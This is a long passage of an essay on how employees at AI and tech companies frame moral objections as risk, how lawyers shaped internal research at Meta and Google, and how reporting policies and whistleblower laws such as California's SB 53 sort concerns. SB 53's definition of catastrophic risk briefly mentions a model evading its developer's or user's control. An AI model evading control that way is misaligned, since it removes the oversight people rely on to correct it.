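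Power thought this made people less candid. Universities, for instance, had begun to write blander references for students, so employers learned less from them. Each rule and precaution might be reasonable, but together they led people to hide their opinions or express them only "in coded form". Power called this environment "morally thin". It resembles moral muteness, but with fear of blame as the main cause, whereas Bird and Waters put more weight on managers' wish to preserve harmony and look effective.

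Power was lecturing to accountants long before chatbots, and he gave examples rather than measurements of how candid people used to be. He also conceded that a company whose main asset is its brand acts rationally when it protects its reputation. His distinction still helps in reading a memo from an AI company. "Users may become dependent" and "users may sue us" can both be listed as risks, but a good legal disclaimer might remove only the risk of being sued.

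Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that lawmakers who treat AI's harms as risks usually assume that people will use the technology, then look for ways to fix it, and give little attention to the possibility of not using it. Her argument is about regulation, but it bears on companies because they have to turn regulation into internal procedures. Orwat and colleagues similarly argue that a team that concentrates on a fairness score may neglect to ask whether it should use an AI system at all.

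Kaminski also worries that risk assessments make policy choices look like technical ones. For example, when regulators used animal studies to judge the danger of carcinogens in food, they used a factor of 100 to convert the results to humans. The number looked scientific, but choosing it meant deciding how cautious to be. AI teams make comparable decisions when they choose which errors to reduce, because no calculation can determine which mistake is worse. Doctors usually care more about missing a disease, while criminal courts usually care more about convicting an innocent person.

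Her third criticism is that risk regulation focuses on possible future losses and often gives people who have already been harmed no route to compensation. The same focus on the future affects the employee with the books. The company has already copied them, so to describe a risk she has to find something that hasn't happened yet, and the most obvious candidate is a lawsuit.

Kaminski doesn't want lawmakers to abandon risk regulation, and thinks it may be a good enough fit for AI in many ways. Some risk regulation also begins with a prohibition. American regulators keep a new medicine off the market until they judge it safe enough, and the EU AI Act bans certain kinds of social scoring and predictive policing as "unacceptable risks". Her criticism therefore applies mainly to lighter rules that let a product go ahead unless someone shows a problem. An employee's risk memo is more likely to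 stop a launch if the company puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch.

### Why risk language can be moral language

For people who judge actions by their consequences, such as utilitarians, a risk estimate can be the whole moral argument. Kaminski quotes the legal scholar William Boyd, who finds a "deep affinity" between risk thinking and this kind of ethics. Boyd argues that risk is less neutral than it seems. The affinity also means that someone can state a moral view sincerely and completely in terms of risk. But utilitarians don't have to accept the expected-loss formula, and some may give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

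The critics are right that the formula leaves out rights, but people who start from rights have no finished method for uncertain harms either. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely a rights-violating harm must be before imposing the risk violates someone's rights. If any increase in someone's chance of death counts, nobody may drive through a town. The alternative is to count only increases above some threshold, but Nozick saw no natural place to set one in a tradition that counts stealing even a pin as a violation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that none of the standard moral theories deals with risk satisfactorily.

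A statement can also describe a risk and make a moral accusation at once, as when an employee says, "We are exposing the public to a danger it never agreed to." Placani argues in *When the Risk of Harm Harms* that intentionally imposing a risk on others without their consent can wrong them.

Risk claims also have practical advantages. Suppose the employee worried about lonely users says that the chatbot discourages them from seeing friends in 3% of long conversations. A colleague can check that figure, and the team can measure it again after retraining the model. The claim "we are taking advantage of lonely people" is much harder to test. Checking matters because employees with strong moral convictions can be mistaken about the facts. Despite their objections, Orwat and colleagues acknowledge that numbers would make it easier to set limits, compare designs and monitor a system after release.

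Colleagues can also agree on a risk without agreeing on ethics. A utilitarian, a devout Christian and an engineer with no patience for moral philosophy can all want to prevent a massacre, and they can fund a safeguard without first agreeing on why. In Data & Society's *Too Big a Word* (2020), Moss and Jacob Metcalf defend ordinary company procedure on related grounds, saying that compliance work makes everyone take part and makes somebody responsible for deciding. They think people who want justice from technology companies probably can't get it without such procedures, even though companies can also use them as cover.

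Risk language can also be forceful. An employee who warns that her company's work could cause human extinction has made one of the gravest charges possible, whether or not she uses the word "wrong". Multiplying probability by harm may even give her warning too much weight. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, enough to outweigh most other items on a company's list. A company that took this arithmetic literally could rank a speculative worry about extinction above a well-documented worry about consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats this as a general problem, in which tiny probabilities of enormous stakes implausibly dominate a decision, and notes that it affects people who reject consequentialism too.

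### A test for translation

One way to tell whether a risk memo is a disguised moral objection is to ask whether its writer would still object if the stated risk were gone.

A company lawyer who warns about copyright suits would probably stop once the courts had ruled in the company's favour, because her concern was the legal risk. The employee in the worked example would keep objecting because the authors still hadn't agreed, so she was restating a moral objection as a risk. A researcher who fears that a model could help build a weapon would presumably drop her objection if she became convinced that it couldn't. The facial recognition researcher who told management that his team was too small probably wouldn't have been satisfied with a bigger one.

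The remaining objection may not be a moral one. Someone who cites legal exposure might dislike the project or want its budget. It may also concern another risk and still be moral. An employee who talks about lawsuits because she thinks users will die has restated a moral concern by turning a danger to other people into a danger to the company.

People don't always know how they would react if the risk they cite were removed, and an employee who is used to business arguments may have come to believe them. Her reaction when a court rules or an engineer fixes the fault is sometimes better evidence than her prediction, because colleagues can see whether she is satisfied or comes back with a new argument against the same product. A manager can also ask her earlier, "If the lawyers cleared this tomorrow, would you be happy with it?" If she answers no, she can explain what else is bothering her.

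## When companies tell staff which words to use

Most of the employees described so far chose their own words. Others had less choice because their company told them which terms to avoid or had someone else edit what they wrote. An employee in this position who stated her objection plainly isn't morally mute, but readers of the final document may never learn that she objected.

Companies restrict the words staff use for several reasons. In emails about Project Maven, a military contract, Google staff worried about publicity. Microsoft has filtered employees' emails for certain political terms. In research on a product's harms, though, the usual reason is the risk of a lawsuit.

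### How lawsuits affect what staff write

Someone who sues a company in the United States can demand relevant documents from it through a process called discovery. These include emails, chat messages and draft slides as well as finished reports, so a jury may read an employee's hastily written message years later.

What a company knew often affects the outcome of a lawsuit. In 2023 more than 40 US states sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over harm to young users. They argued in part that Meta told the public its products were safe when its leaders knew otherwise. An internal message such as "we know this hurts teenagers" would be valuable evidence for that claim, even if its author was junior or guessing. EPIC, a privacy organization, notes that the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages.

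Lawyers fear that jurors will see damaging internal writing, as happened in two trials in August 2026. In Tennessee, according to the legal news service MLex (2026), jurors saw messages in which a Meta researcher called the states' allegations "somewhat hard to refute" and compared the company's strategy to that of tobacco firms. In California, according to Fortune (2026), jurors saw an internal document on how Meta responds to regulators, which included the sentence "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine."

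Lawyers therefore advise staff to write differently, or to write less. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) describes lawyers' standard advice to staff, which is that a court may see their documents and that they should not create any that differ from the company's final position. One legal guide cautions against writing "this is negligence" even in notes. Another recommends telling managers to stop writing memos about a dispute.

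Staff can also bring in a lawyer, since attorney-client privilege generally keeps confidential requests for legal advice out of discovery. After Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal documents in 2021, Meta suggested two options to its researchers, according to *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim*. They could involve lawyers, or write more vaguely and avoid terms such as "not compliant" and "illegal". PhilSTAR Life reports that the company also advised them to "be mindful" of how they framed studies on sensitive topics, including children, race and harassment.

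If staff follow this advice, the written record contains fewer moral and legal judgments than they made. Someone who later searches the company's files for "harmful" or "illegal" might find little and wrongly conclude that nobody was worried. Taking a worry to a lawyer keeps it confidential, but the lawyer's job is to answer legal questions, and she may have no reason to consider whether a lawful practice is wrong.

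AI companies face the same pressure. MLex's *Meta must submit internal documents for review in AI copyright case* (2025) reports that, in a copyright case writers brought over AI training, a federal judge ordered Meta to let him review internal documents it had called privileged. An employee who writes a message objecting to training on books without consent has to assume that the writers' lawyers may one day read it.

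### The case for careful wording

The Chamber represents businesses and filed its brief in support of Meta, but some of its reasons are good. Employees often state legal conclusions they aren't qualified to draw. An engineer who writes "this is illegal" may have misread the law, and a court may mistake her speculation for the company's considered view. The guide that warns against "this is negligence" also tells employees to make clear when they are giving an opinion that goes beyond what they know, which still lets them put a concern on record.

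Careful wording can also be more accurate. Suppose an employee writes, "We know our chatbot is destroying people's friendships, and it's probably illegal." A lawyer might change this to "In our survey, 12% of heavy users said they saw friends less often than before. We don't yet know why, and the legal team should check our obligations." Colleagues would learn more from this version, but they would learn nothing about the problem if the lawyer instead wrote "Heavy users are highly engaged".

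Some company rules limit how staff describe what they found, and others limit what staff may investigate, record or pass on. The need for accuracy supports many rules about wording, but it rarely supports hiding a sound result. Even a good rule about wording can still remove a moral objection from what staff write, as can happen when they restate the objection as a risk estimate.

A rule meant to ensure accuracy should apply to reassuring claims as well as alarming ones. A lawyer who deletes "this product is dangerous" because the author can't support it should also delete an unsupported "this product is perfectly safe".

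### Google's review of sensitive research

In 2020, Google added a review of research on "sensitive topics". Its researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the categorization of people by race, gender or politics, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). The report quotes an internal page that justified the review on the grounds that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) lists other subjects Google considered sensitive, including the oil industry, China, recommendation systems, and bias in Google's own services.

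In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers who had written a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this didn't mean hiding from "the real challenges".

The manager's request was nominally about wording, but it seems to have affected the paper's conclusions as well as its tone. The draft had warned that these systems could promote disinformation and discriminatory results, and lead to political polarization. The published version replaced that passage, according to part of the report that Hasnain reposted. The request also fails the test of applying in both directions, since the manager asked for a positive tone rather than an accurate one. Google declined to comment to Reuters.

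The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper was about its findings from the start. Gebru, who led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, had co-written a paper arguing that training large language models was expensive and did considerable environmental harm, and that the models could pick up racist, sexist and abusive language. *An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'* (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Google told her to withdraw the paper or take her name off it.

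Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". Gebru called the company's reasons a smokescreen to stifle criticism. Google says it accepted her resignation, while Ryan and colleagues say it fired her.

A company can reasonably refuse to put its name to work it considers weak. But taking Gebru's name off the paper wouldn't have improved the research, so Google was probably also concerned about being associated with the conclusions.

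The paper came out in 2021 despite Google's objections, and Mitchell also left the company. Large language models have since become one of Google's main products, so a Google researcher who criticized them now would be criticizing the company's business much more directly than Gebru was in 2020.

### Meta's lawyers and its researchers

The most detailed evidence of a company telling staff which words to use comes from Meta. It concerns social media and virtual reality more than AI models, although Instagram uses algorithms to choose what people see.

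Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company controlled research at every stage. In one of his studies, 44% of people who used Meta's virtual reality headsets reported some harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. According to the *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Meta told him to present such harms as an industry-wide problem and not to single out its own product.

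That instruction was partly about words, but others limited the research itself. Sattizahn says that after his research linked virtual reality to emotional harm, especially among women, a Meta lawyer told him to remove every survey question about emotions or psychological wellbeing. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he recalls that when he objected, she replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it." He also says that Meta had him erase evidence of children in Germany receiving demands for sex acts. WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms* reports that Cayce Savage, who researched youth safety at Meta, testified that the company told her not to study what kinds of harm children were experiencing.

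Rules about what researchers may find out can do more lasting damage than a softened report, because a careful reader may see through a vague sentence, but nobody can recover answers to a question the survey never asked. Savage (2025) suggested one reason a company might prefer not to know. She said that if Meta acknowledged that underage children were using its headsets, the law would require it to remove them, and it would lose users.

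Meta denied the allegations, which a spokesperson called "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", according to Serino. The company said its lawyers never edit results, and that it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and wellbeing in virtual reality since 2022. It also said privacy law required it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sattizahn replied that the researchers hadn't interviewed the child directly or collected identifying details, and that the child's mother had agreed to the interview. Approving that many studies means Meta didn't ban the subject, but its lawyers could still have narrowed the questions.

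A chat from July 2023 is better evidence of what lawyers did to a particular document, because Instagram staff were describing the edits as they happened. The staff were preparing slides for senior executives, including Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. MLex reports that lawyers changed a statement that teenagers and parents "are worried about social media" to say that they "care deeply" about it. A jury in Oakland, California, saw the chat in August 2026, in a trial between Meta and 29 states.

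The lawyers also removed figures showing that teenagers on Instagram were seeing content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate, and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the adult rate. Francesco Fogu, a director of product design, wrote in the chat that the edits "could change the outcome of the discussions". A colleague guessed that the lawyers didn't want "a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify.

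Removing the figures plainly restricted the findings. Changing "worried" to "care deeply" also removed a fact about how parents and teenagers felt, because people can care deeply about something they enjoy. Fogu, however, testified that the two meant "the same thing".

Meta's witnesses gave a milder account. Fogu said that when the lawyers removed data from the beginning of the presentation, his team made sure to include it later, and that the meeting led to Teen Accounts, a set of protections Instagram launched in 2024. Mosseri said he hadn't known about the chat and had never encouraged people to bring him less information. If Fogu is right, the executives got the data and acted on it, but nobody can tell whether they would have acted sooner or done more if they had seen it on the opening slides.

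### What the courts decided

Several courts have considered whether Meta could keep its lawyers' advice to researchers secret. In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the Superior Court of the District of Columbia ruled in October 2025 on four internal documents dated from late 2022 to July 2023. In two of them, researchers relayed advice to remove material showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable. In another, they discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health.

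Judge Yvonne Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used this advice to obscure its liability, and ordered the company to hand over the documents. Probable cause is a low standard, and she expressly left open whether Meta had committed any misconduct. Meta called the conversations "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

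A federal magistrate judge in California read the same four documents and disagreed. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains that staff discussed some of the changes without making them. They did change a set of slides, but Meta had kept the earlier versions, so it hadn't destroyed any evidence. The D.C. Court of Appeals still declined to overturn Williams' order (MLex, *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential*, 2026).

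Both judges were deciding what the other side in a lawsuit could see. A company can satisfy a court by saving every draft. But if its executives read only the last one, an edit can still keep a worry from the people who could act on it, even though no evidence was destroyed.

Privilege also protects less than some lawyers seem to assume. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in the Oakland trial, said that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are generally business advice, which privilege doesn't cover, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She then let the states use the full Instagram chat. The jury saw both the figures and evidence that the lawyers had removed them from the slides.

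The day after that testimony, the states announced that Meta had agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The settlement ended the trial before a verdict, so the court never ruled on whether the edits had helped Meta mislead anyone.

### OpenAI's economists

The dispute at OpenAI is closer to current AI work, but there is much less public evidence about it. The economist Tom Cunningham left the company in September 2025 after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research there. WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports that his parting message described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing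 Company of Silencing Research* says that at least one other member of the team had left in recent months.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal memo that he wasn't against discussing "hard subjects". He argued that because OpenAI is a leader in AI, it should "build the solutions" as well as raise problems. The company also said it had hired a chief economist and broadened its economic research, according to a summary of the WIRED report.

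The complaint was about which findings OpenAI would let the public see. Nobody reported a list of forbidden words or said that the economists couldn't speak frankly to their own managers. The account relies on unnamed sources and leaked messages, and Cunningham declined to comment. Outsiders therefore can't compare a suppressed paper with a published one, as they can compare two versions of Meta's slides.

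Kwon's position reasonably describes what a company should do about the problems it finds, but it would be a poor rule for deciding what to publish. Economists can often measure job losses long before anyone knows how to prevent them. If they had to wait for a solution before publishing, the public would hear last about the problems that are hardest to solve.

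## How reporting policies and whistleblower law sort concerns

An employee who reports a worry formally has to fit it into a category that the company or the law recognizes. Company policies mostly cover broken rules and harmful products, and whistleblower laws mostly protect staff who report that their employer broke the law. Someone who thinks a practice is wrong but allowed by both the law and company policy may have to restate her objection before she can use the policy or the law.

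### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 2026, divides concerns into misconduct and AI safety concerns, and the company handles the two very differently.

OpenAI defines misconduct as conduct that "violates law, regulation, or OpenAI policy" or presents a workplace health and safety risk. Its examples include fraud, harassment, leaks to the media and intentional violations of its AI policies. The company defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith worry that its technology "could pose a risk of harm" to customers, other people or society as a whole, even if nobody has broken a rule. Examples include potential misuse, biased outputs that could cause harm, and weaknesses in data governance.

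OpenAI investigates credible misconduct reports, usually through its Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security team. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether someone broke a law or policy. The investigator and the appropriate manager then agree on the outcome, including any discipline. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious.

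When an OpenAI employee raises an AI safety concern, Compliance staff consult experts on the subject to find out whether "the right decision makers" are making or have made the decision with enough information. They can pass the concern to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that it concerns a business or policy decision in which the appropriate people are already involved. OpenAI tells staff that this process isn't a formal investigation, because it exists to give decision-makers more input. The company promises to tell the employee when the review ends but sets no deadline.

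The difference is reasonable because researchers can disagree in good faith about how dangerous a model is, and an investigator can't settle that by interviewing witnesses. OpenAI prefers that staff discuss such concerns during research and launch planning, where people know the background.

But a decision can follow the right procedure and still be wrong. Suppose an employee objects that a companion feature takes advantage of lonely users. Compliance finds that the product lead, the safety team and the lawyers all discussed the feature with the usage data in front of them. The review could end there, even though nobody has answered her moral objection.

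OpenAI prepares staff for that outcome. It asks those who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". A company couldn't function if everyone who lost an argument treated the decision as a scandal. But well-meaning people can debate a question at length and still do something wrong, and a test of how they decided does little to help an employee who believes they have.

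An employee can sometimes report the same event as either a safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as an AI safety concern, but it treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An employee who discovers that a team skipped a required test could report that the testing was inadequate, or that the team skipped it on purpose. The second report is more likely to start a formal investigation, but she would have to accuse her colleagues of a deliberate violation that she may not be able to prove.

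### What changed after 2024

The first public version of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) used "ethical" in a narrow sense. It listed "ethical violations or illegal or improper practices" as one kind of concern and gave fraud, theft, embezzlement, bribery and kickbacks as examples. It described AI safety concerns as violations of laws, regulations or company policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI. The list wasn't exhaustive, but it didn't include an employee's worry that a lawful model was dangerous.

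She could have used a separate route for concerns about "business or policy decisions", which included research plans, launches and the company's general direction. OpenAI referred these concerns to the teams responsible for each subject, so an objection to a launch might go to the people who had planned it.

The 2026 policy has no category called ethical violations, but it covers harm that breaks no rule, which is a gain for an employee worried about lonely users. The old route for business decisions is now one possible outcome of a safety review.

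The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, had assessed the 2024 policy and sent OpenAI its criticisms, though OpenAI said it was already revising the policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) concludes that the new version at least partly addresses eight of the group's 13 recommendations, and calls it the most comprehensive policy from any frontier AI company. But AIWI found no way for an employee to appeal a decision or take it directly to the board's safety committee. It also noted that OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding beyond what statutes already require.

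### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published a reporting policy in December 2025. It covers only suspected noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework for catastrophic risks, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Staff can report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if the report is about that officer. Anthropic said other policies covered breaches of law and other misconduct, but it hadn't made those policies public. It committed to monitoring and reviewing how well the reporting policy works, which AIWI said no other frontier company had publicly done.

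To use this policy, an employee has to connect her worry to a commitment in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026). That is feasible if she thinks the company skipped a safeguard against biological weapons, but much harder if she thinks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, makes lonely users dependent, because the RSP deals with catastrophes. Anthropic can also change which concerns qualify by rewriting the RSP, whose version 3.4 took effect in July 2026.

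Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a public account of its safety practices updated in July 2026, describes two other channels: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, and a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. The worry about lonely users would fit in the forum. But Anthropic describes only the RSP channel as anonymous. Unless its unpublished policies offer another anonymous route, an employee who is afraid to give her name has a strong reason to look for an RSP violation in whatever is bothering her.

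### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies as of January 2026, according to AIWI. xAI did answer questions about its policy in a survey that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, conducted for its ratings of AI companies (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025).

On paper, xAI's policy accepts a wide range of concerns. In a survey, the company said the policy covered breaches of law, credible safety concerns even when no policy has been violated, pressure to suppress such concerns, and misleading communications about what its AI can do. OpenAI, answering the same survey about its 2024 policy, did not select misleading communications.

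But xAI also said that its human resources department ran the process, needed management's approval to start an investigation, and did not accept anonymous reports. The broad definition let employees raise almost any safety worry in their own words, but it did little for those whose worry was about the managers who had to approve an investigation. These answers date from 2025, and xAI may have changed its rules since.

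### California's two laws

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Under the text of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an employee who reports a danger that isn't illegal gets protection from retaliation only if she meets several conditions:

- She is a "covered employee", meaning that her job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone.
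- She has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety".
- The danger comes from a catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.
- In that incident, the model would be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.
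- She reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, points out some odd results. A risk of 49 deaths apparently doesn't qualify. A model that might kill hundreds of people over several months may not qualify either, because those deaths wouldn't come from a single incident. A cyberattack of any size doesn't qualify if a person directs it. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court could read the definition more narrowly.

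The law also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who reported and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. Employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. LawAI notes that an employee could therefore use the channel properly, have her identity exposed, and have no claim under this part of the law if the company punished her.

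Critics disagree about whether the law protects staff who give a warning before harm occurs. San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that, except in the case of a predicted catastrophe, staff get protection only after someone has been hurt. That reading relies on the definition of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm. But the law uses that definition to decide which employees are covered and what companies must report to the state. It protects covered employees who warn of a catastrophic danger before anything happens. The newspaper's account of who lost protection is better supported. Early drafts covered contractors, board members and every employee, until amendments in September 2025 removed most of them.

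Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which predates SB 53, protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. SB 53 made it more useful to AI staff by requiring large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and barring all frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk from their models. According to LawAI, section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of these duties to the authorities, whatever their job.

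SB 53 defines frontier developers by the computing power they use in training, and large frontier developers by their revenue as well. As of January 2026, LawAI knew of two companies that publicly met the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI also met the revenue threshold. Anthropic has nevertheless published a separate compliance framework for SB 53.

### European and federal law

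The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people than California law. OpenAI's appendix for EU staff extends protection to former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders, among others. People covered by it can report a potential breach of EU law even if it is unclear how the law applies. They can go to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities failed to act in time or when the person reporting reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. The EU AI Act specifically requires whistleblower protection at AI companies, according to The Information, a technology news site.

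To qualify for whistleblower protection, European staff must report a possible breach of law. But the AI Act has turned some moral objections into legal ones, such as objections to the kinds of predictive policing it bans.

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies. Bullock and Arnold (2025) recount that current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in a 2024 open letter. The staff argued that ordinary protections were insufficient for the risks that worried them, many of which did not involve breaking the law.

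The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI staff who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security, public health or public safety. It has no 50-death threshold. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls it the strongest of the current proposals. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and the draft Great American AI Act has its own version. All three were still proposals in August 2026.

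A standard similar to their test for danger has protected federal government employees for decades. New York already protects private-sector employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public, and LawAI reads that law as covering significant harm to even one person.

### The four worries under each set of rules

The table below applies these rules to the four example worries. "Covered" means an employee could report the worry more or less as she sees it. "Only if reworded" means she would have to present it as a harm, a danger or a breach of some rule, and have facts to support that claim. Some of these readings are debatable, and a court or compliance team might disagree.

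| Rules | Mass-casualty weapon | Dependent lonely users | Training without consent | Sale for surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AI safety track (2026) | Covered | Covered | Only if reworded | Covered |
| OpenAI, misconduct (2024 and 2026) | Only if reworded | Only if reworded | Only if reworded | Only if reworded |
| Anthropic, RSP channel | Only if reworded | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
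| SB 53, danger to the public | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| California section 1102.5 | Only if reworded | Only if reworded | Only if reworded | Only if reworded |
| EU whistleblower directive | Only if reworded | Only if reworded | Only if reworded | Only if reworded |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Covered | Only if reworded | Only if reworded | Only if reworded |

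The rules cover the worry about a mass-casualty weapon best because lawmakers and companies had that kind of danger in mind. No rule in the table covers the worry about training without consent as stated, because the objection is that nobody asked the writers, and the rules deal with dangers, harms and breaches. An employee could call the training a copyright violation, but her complaint would then depend on how courts rule on copyright.

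The surveillance worry is hard to report in California because a person is directing the model and because SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. An employee who objects to a lawful sale to a federal agency has nothing to report under either California law.

Reporting a legal breach would get an employee more protection, but she can't honestly restate her worry as a breach if the company has broken no law.

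### The incentive to reword

Suppose an engineer who works on a large developer's payment system believes that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If she tells the attorney general that the model is dangerous, SB 53 may not protect her, because assessing that danger isn't her job. If she has good reason to believe that the company skipped a test its published framework requires, she can report that instead, and section 1102.5 protects her.

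The second report also gives the attorney general stronger grounds to act. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a company has broken no law, whereas a large developer that violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. So the engineer has two good reasons to write about the missing test. But the attorney general may then look only at whether the company followed its framework. If it did, the engineer's report will fail, even if the framework is weak and the model is dangerous.

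Inside OpenAI, the employee worried about lonely users faces a similar choice. She can describe the harm and get a review of how the company made its decision. If the facts support it, she can instead allege that a team deliberately ignored a policy on vulnerable users, and an investigator will interview people and look for a violation. That investigation might end with discipline for a colleague and no change to the product.

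Either employee could avoid moral muteness by reporting the breach and adding that she thinks the company is doing something wrong. Sonenshein would call this embellishing the issue. No policy or law described here penalizes her for the addition, but it doesn't help her qualify for protection, and a cautious lawyer might tell her to leave it out. She might also fear that it makes her report look like the kind of disagreement OpenAI asks staff to accept.

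No one knows how often AI staff reword their reports for these reasons. In 2025, AIWI found that none of the major AI companies published data on the results of their reporting systems, although Anthropic had informally shared some information about how much staff used its channel. Even full statistics would show only each report's final category, not what the employee first wanted to say.

### The case for a definite scope

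A law against retaliation has to be specific enough for a court to apply. Under SB 53, an employee who sues has to show that her protected report contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Lawmakers would find it hard to justify such a heavy burden if any statement of moral disapproval could trigger it. A judge can decide whether an employee had reasonable cause to believe in a danger much more easily than whether she had reasonable cause to believe that her employer was exploiting lonely people.

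The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic later publicly supported SB 53. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more would use them unfairly.

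These are good arguments for a clear test, but not for SB 53's particular limits. New York's standard has no threshold of 50 deaths. San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws for the aviation, motor vehicle and rail industries protect employees and contractors who report safety hazards, including hazards that break no law. Sayidali and colleagues add that courts applying the federal standard for government employees haven't required a catastrophe before an employee can speak up. An AI law could cover smaller dangers and more staff without asking judges to rule on ethics.

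That would still leave out the employee who objects to training without consent. Perhaps the law should leave her out, since companies have to be able to make lawful decisions that some staff consider wrong. But protection from retaliation would only stop the company from punishing her for objecting, without giving her a veto. A company could promise that much in its own policy with little downside, at least for objections she makes internally.

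OpenAI comes closest to doing so. Its definition of an AI safety concern includes harm to "society" and doesn't require a minimum number of victims or a broken rule. Its ban on retaliation covers anyone who reasonably believes that such a concern needs more attention. An employee could plausibly report all four worries under this definition if she described the lack of consent as a harm to authors. AIWI also noticed that OpenAI doesn't restrict its anonymous line to SB 53's covered employees. Staff there have less need to reword a concern to get it accepted than the table's other rows suggest, but they still have a reason to reword it if they want a formal investigation.

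### Whether staff know and trust the channels

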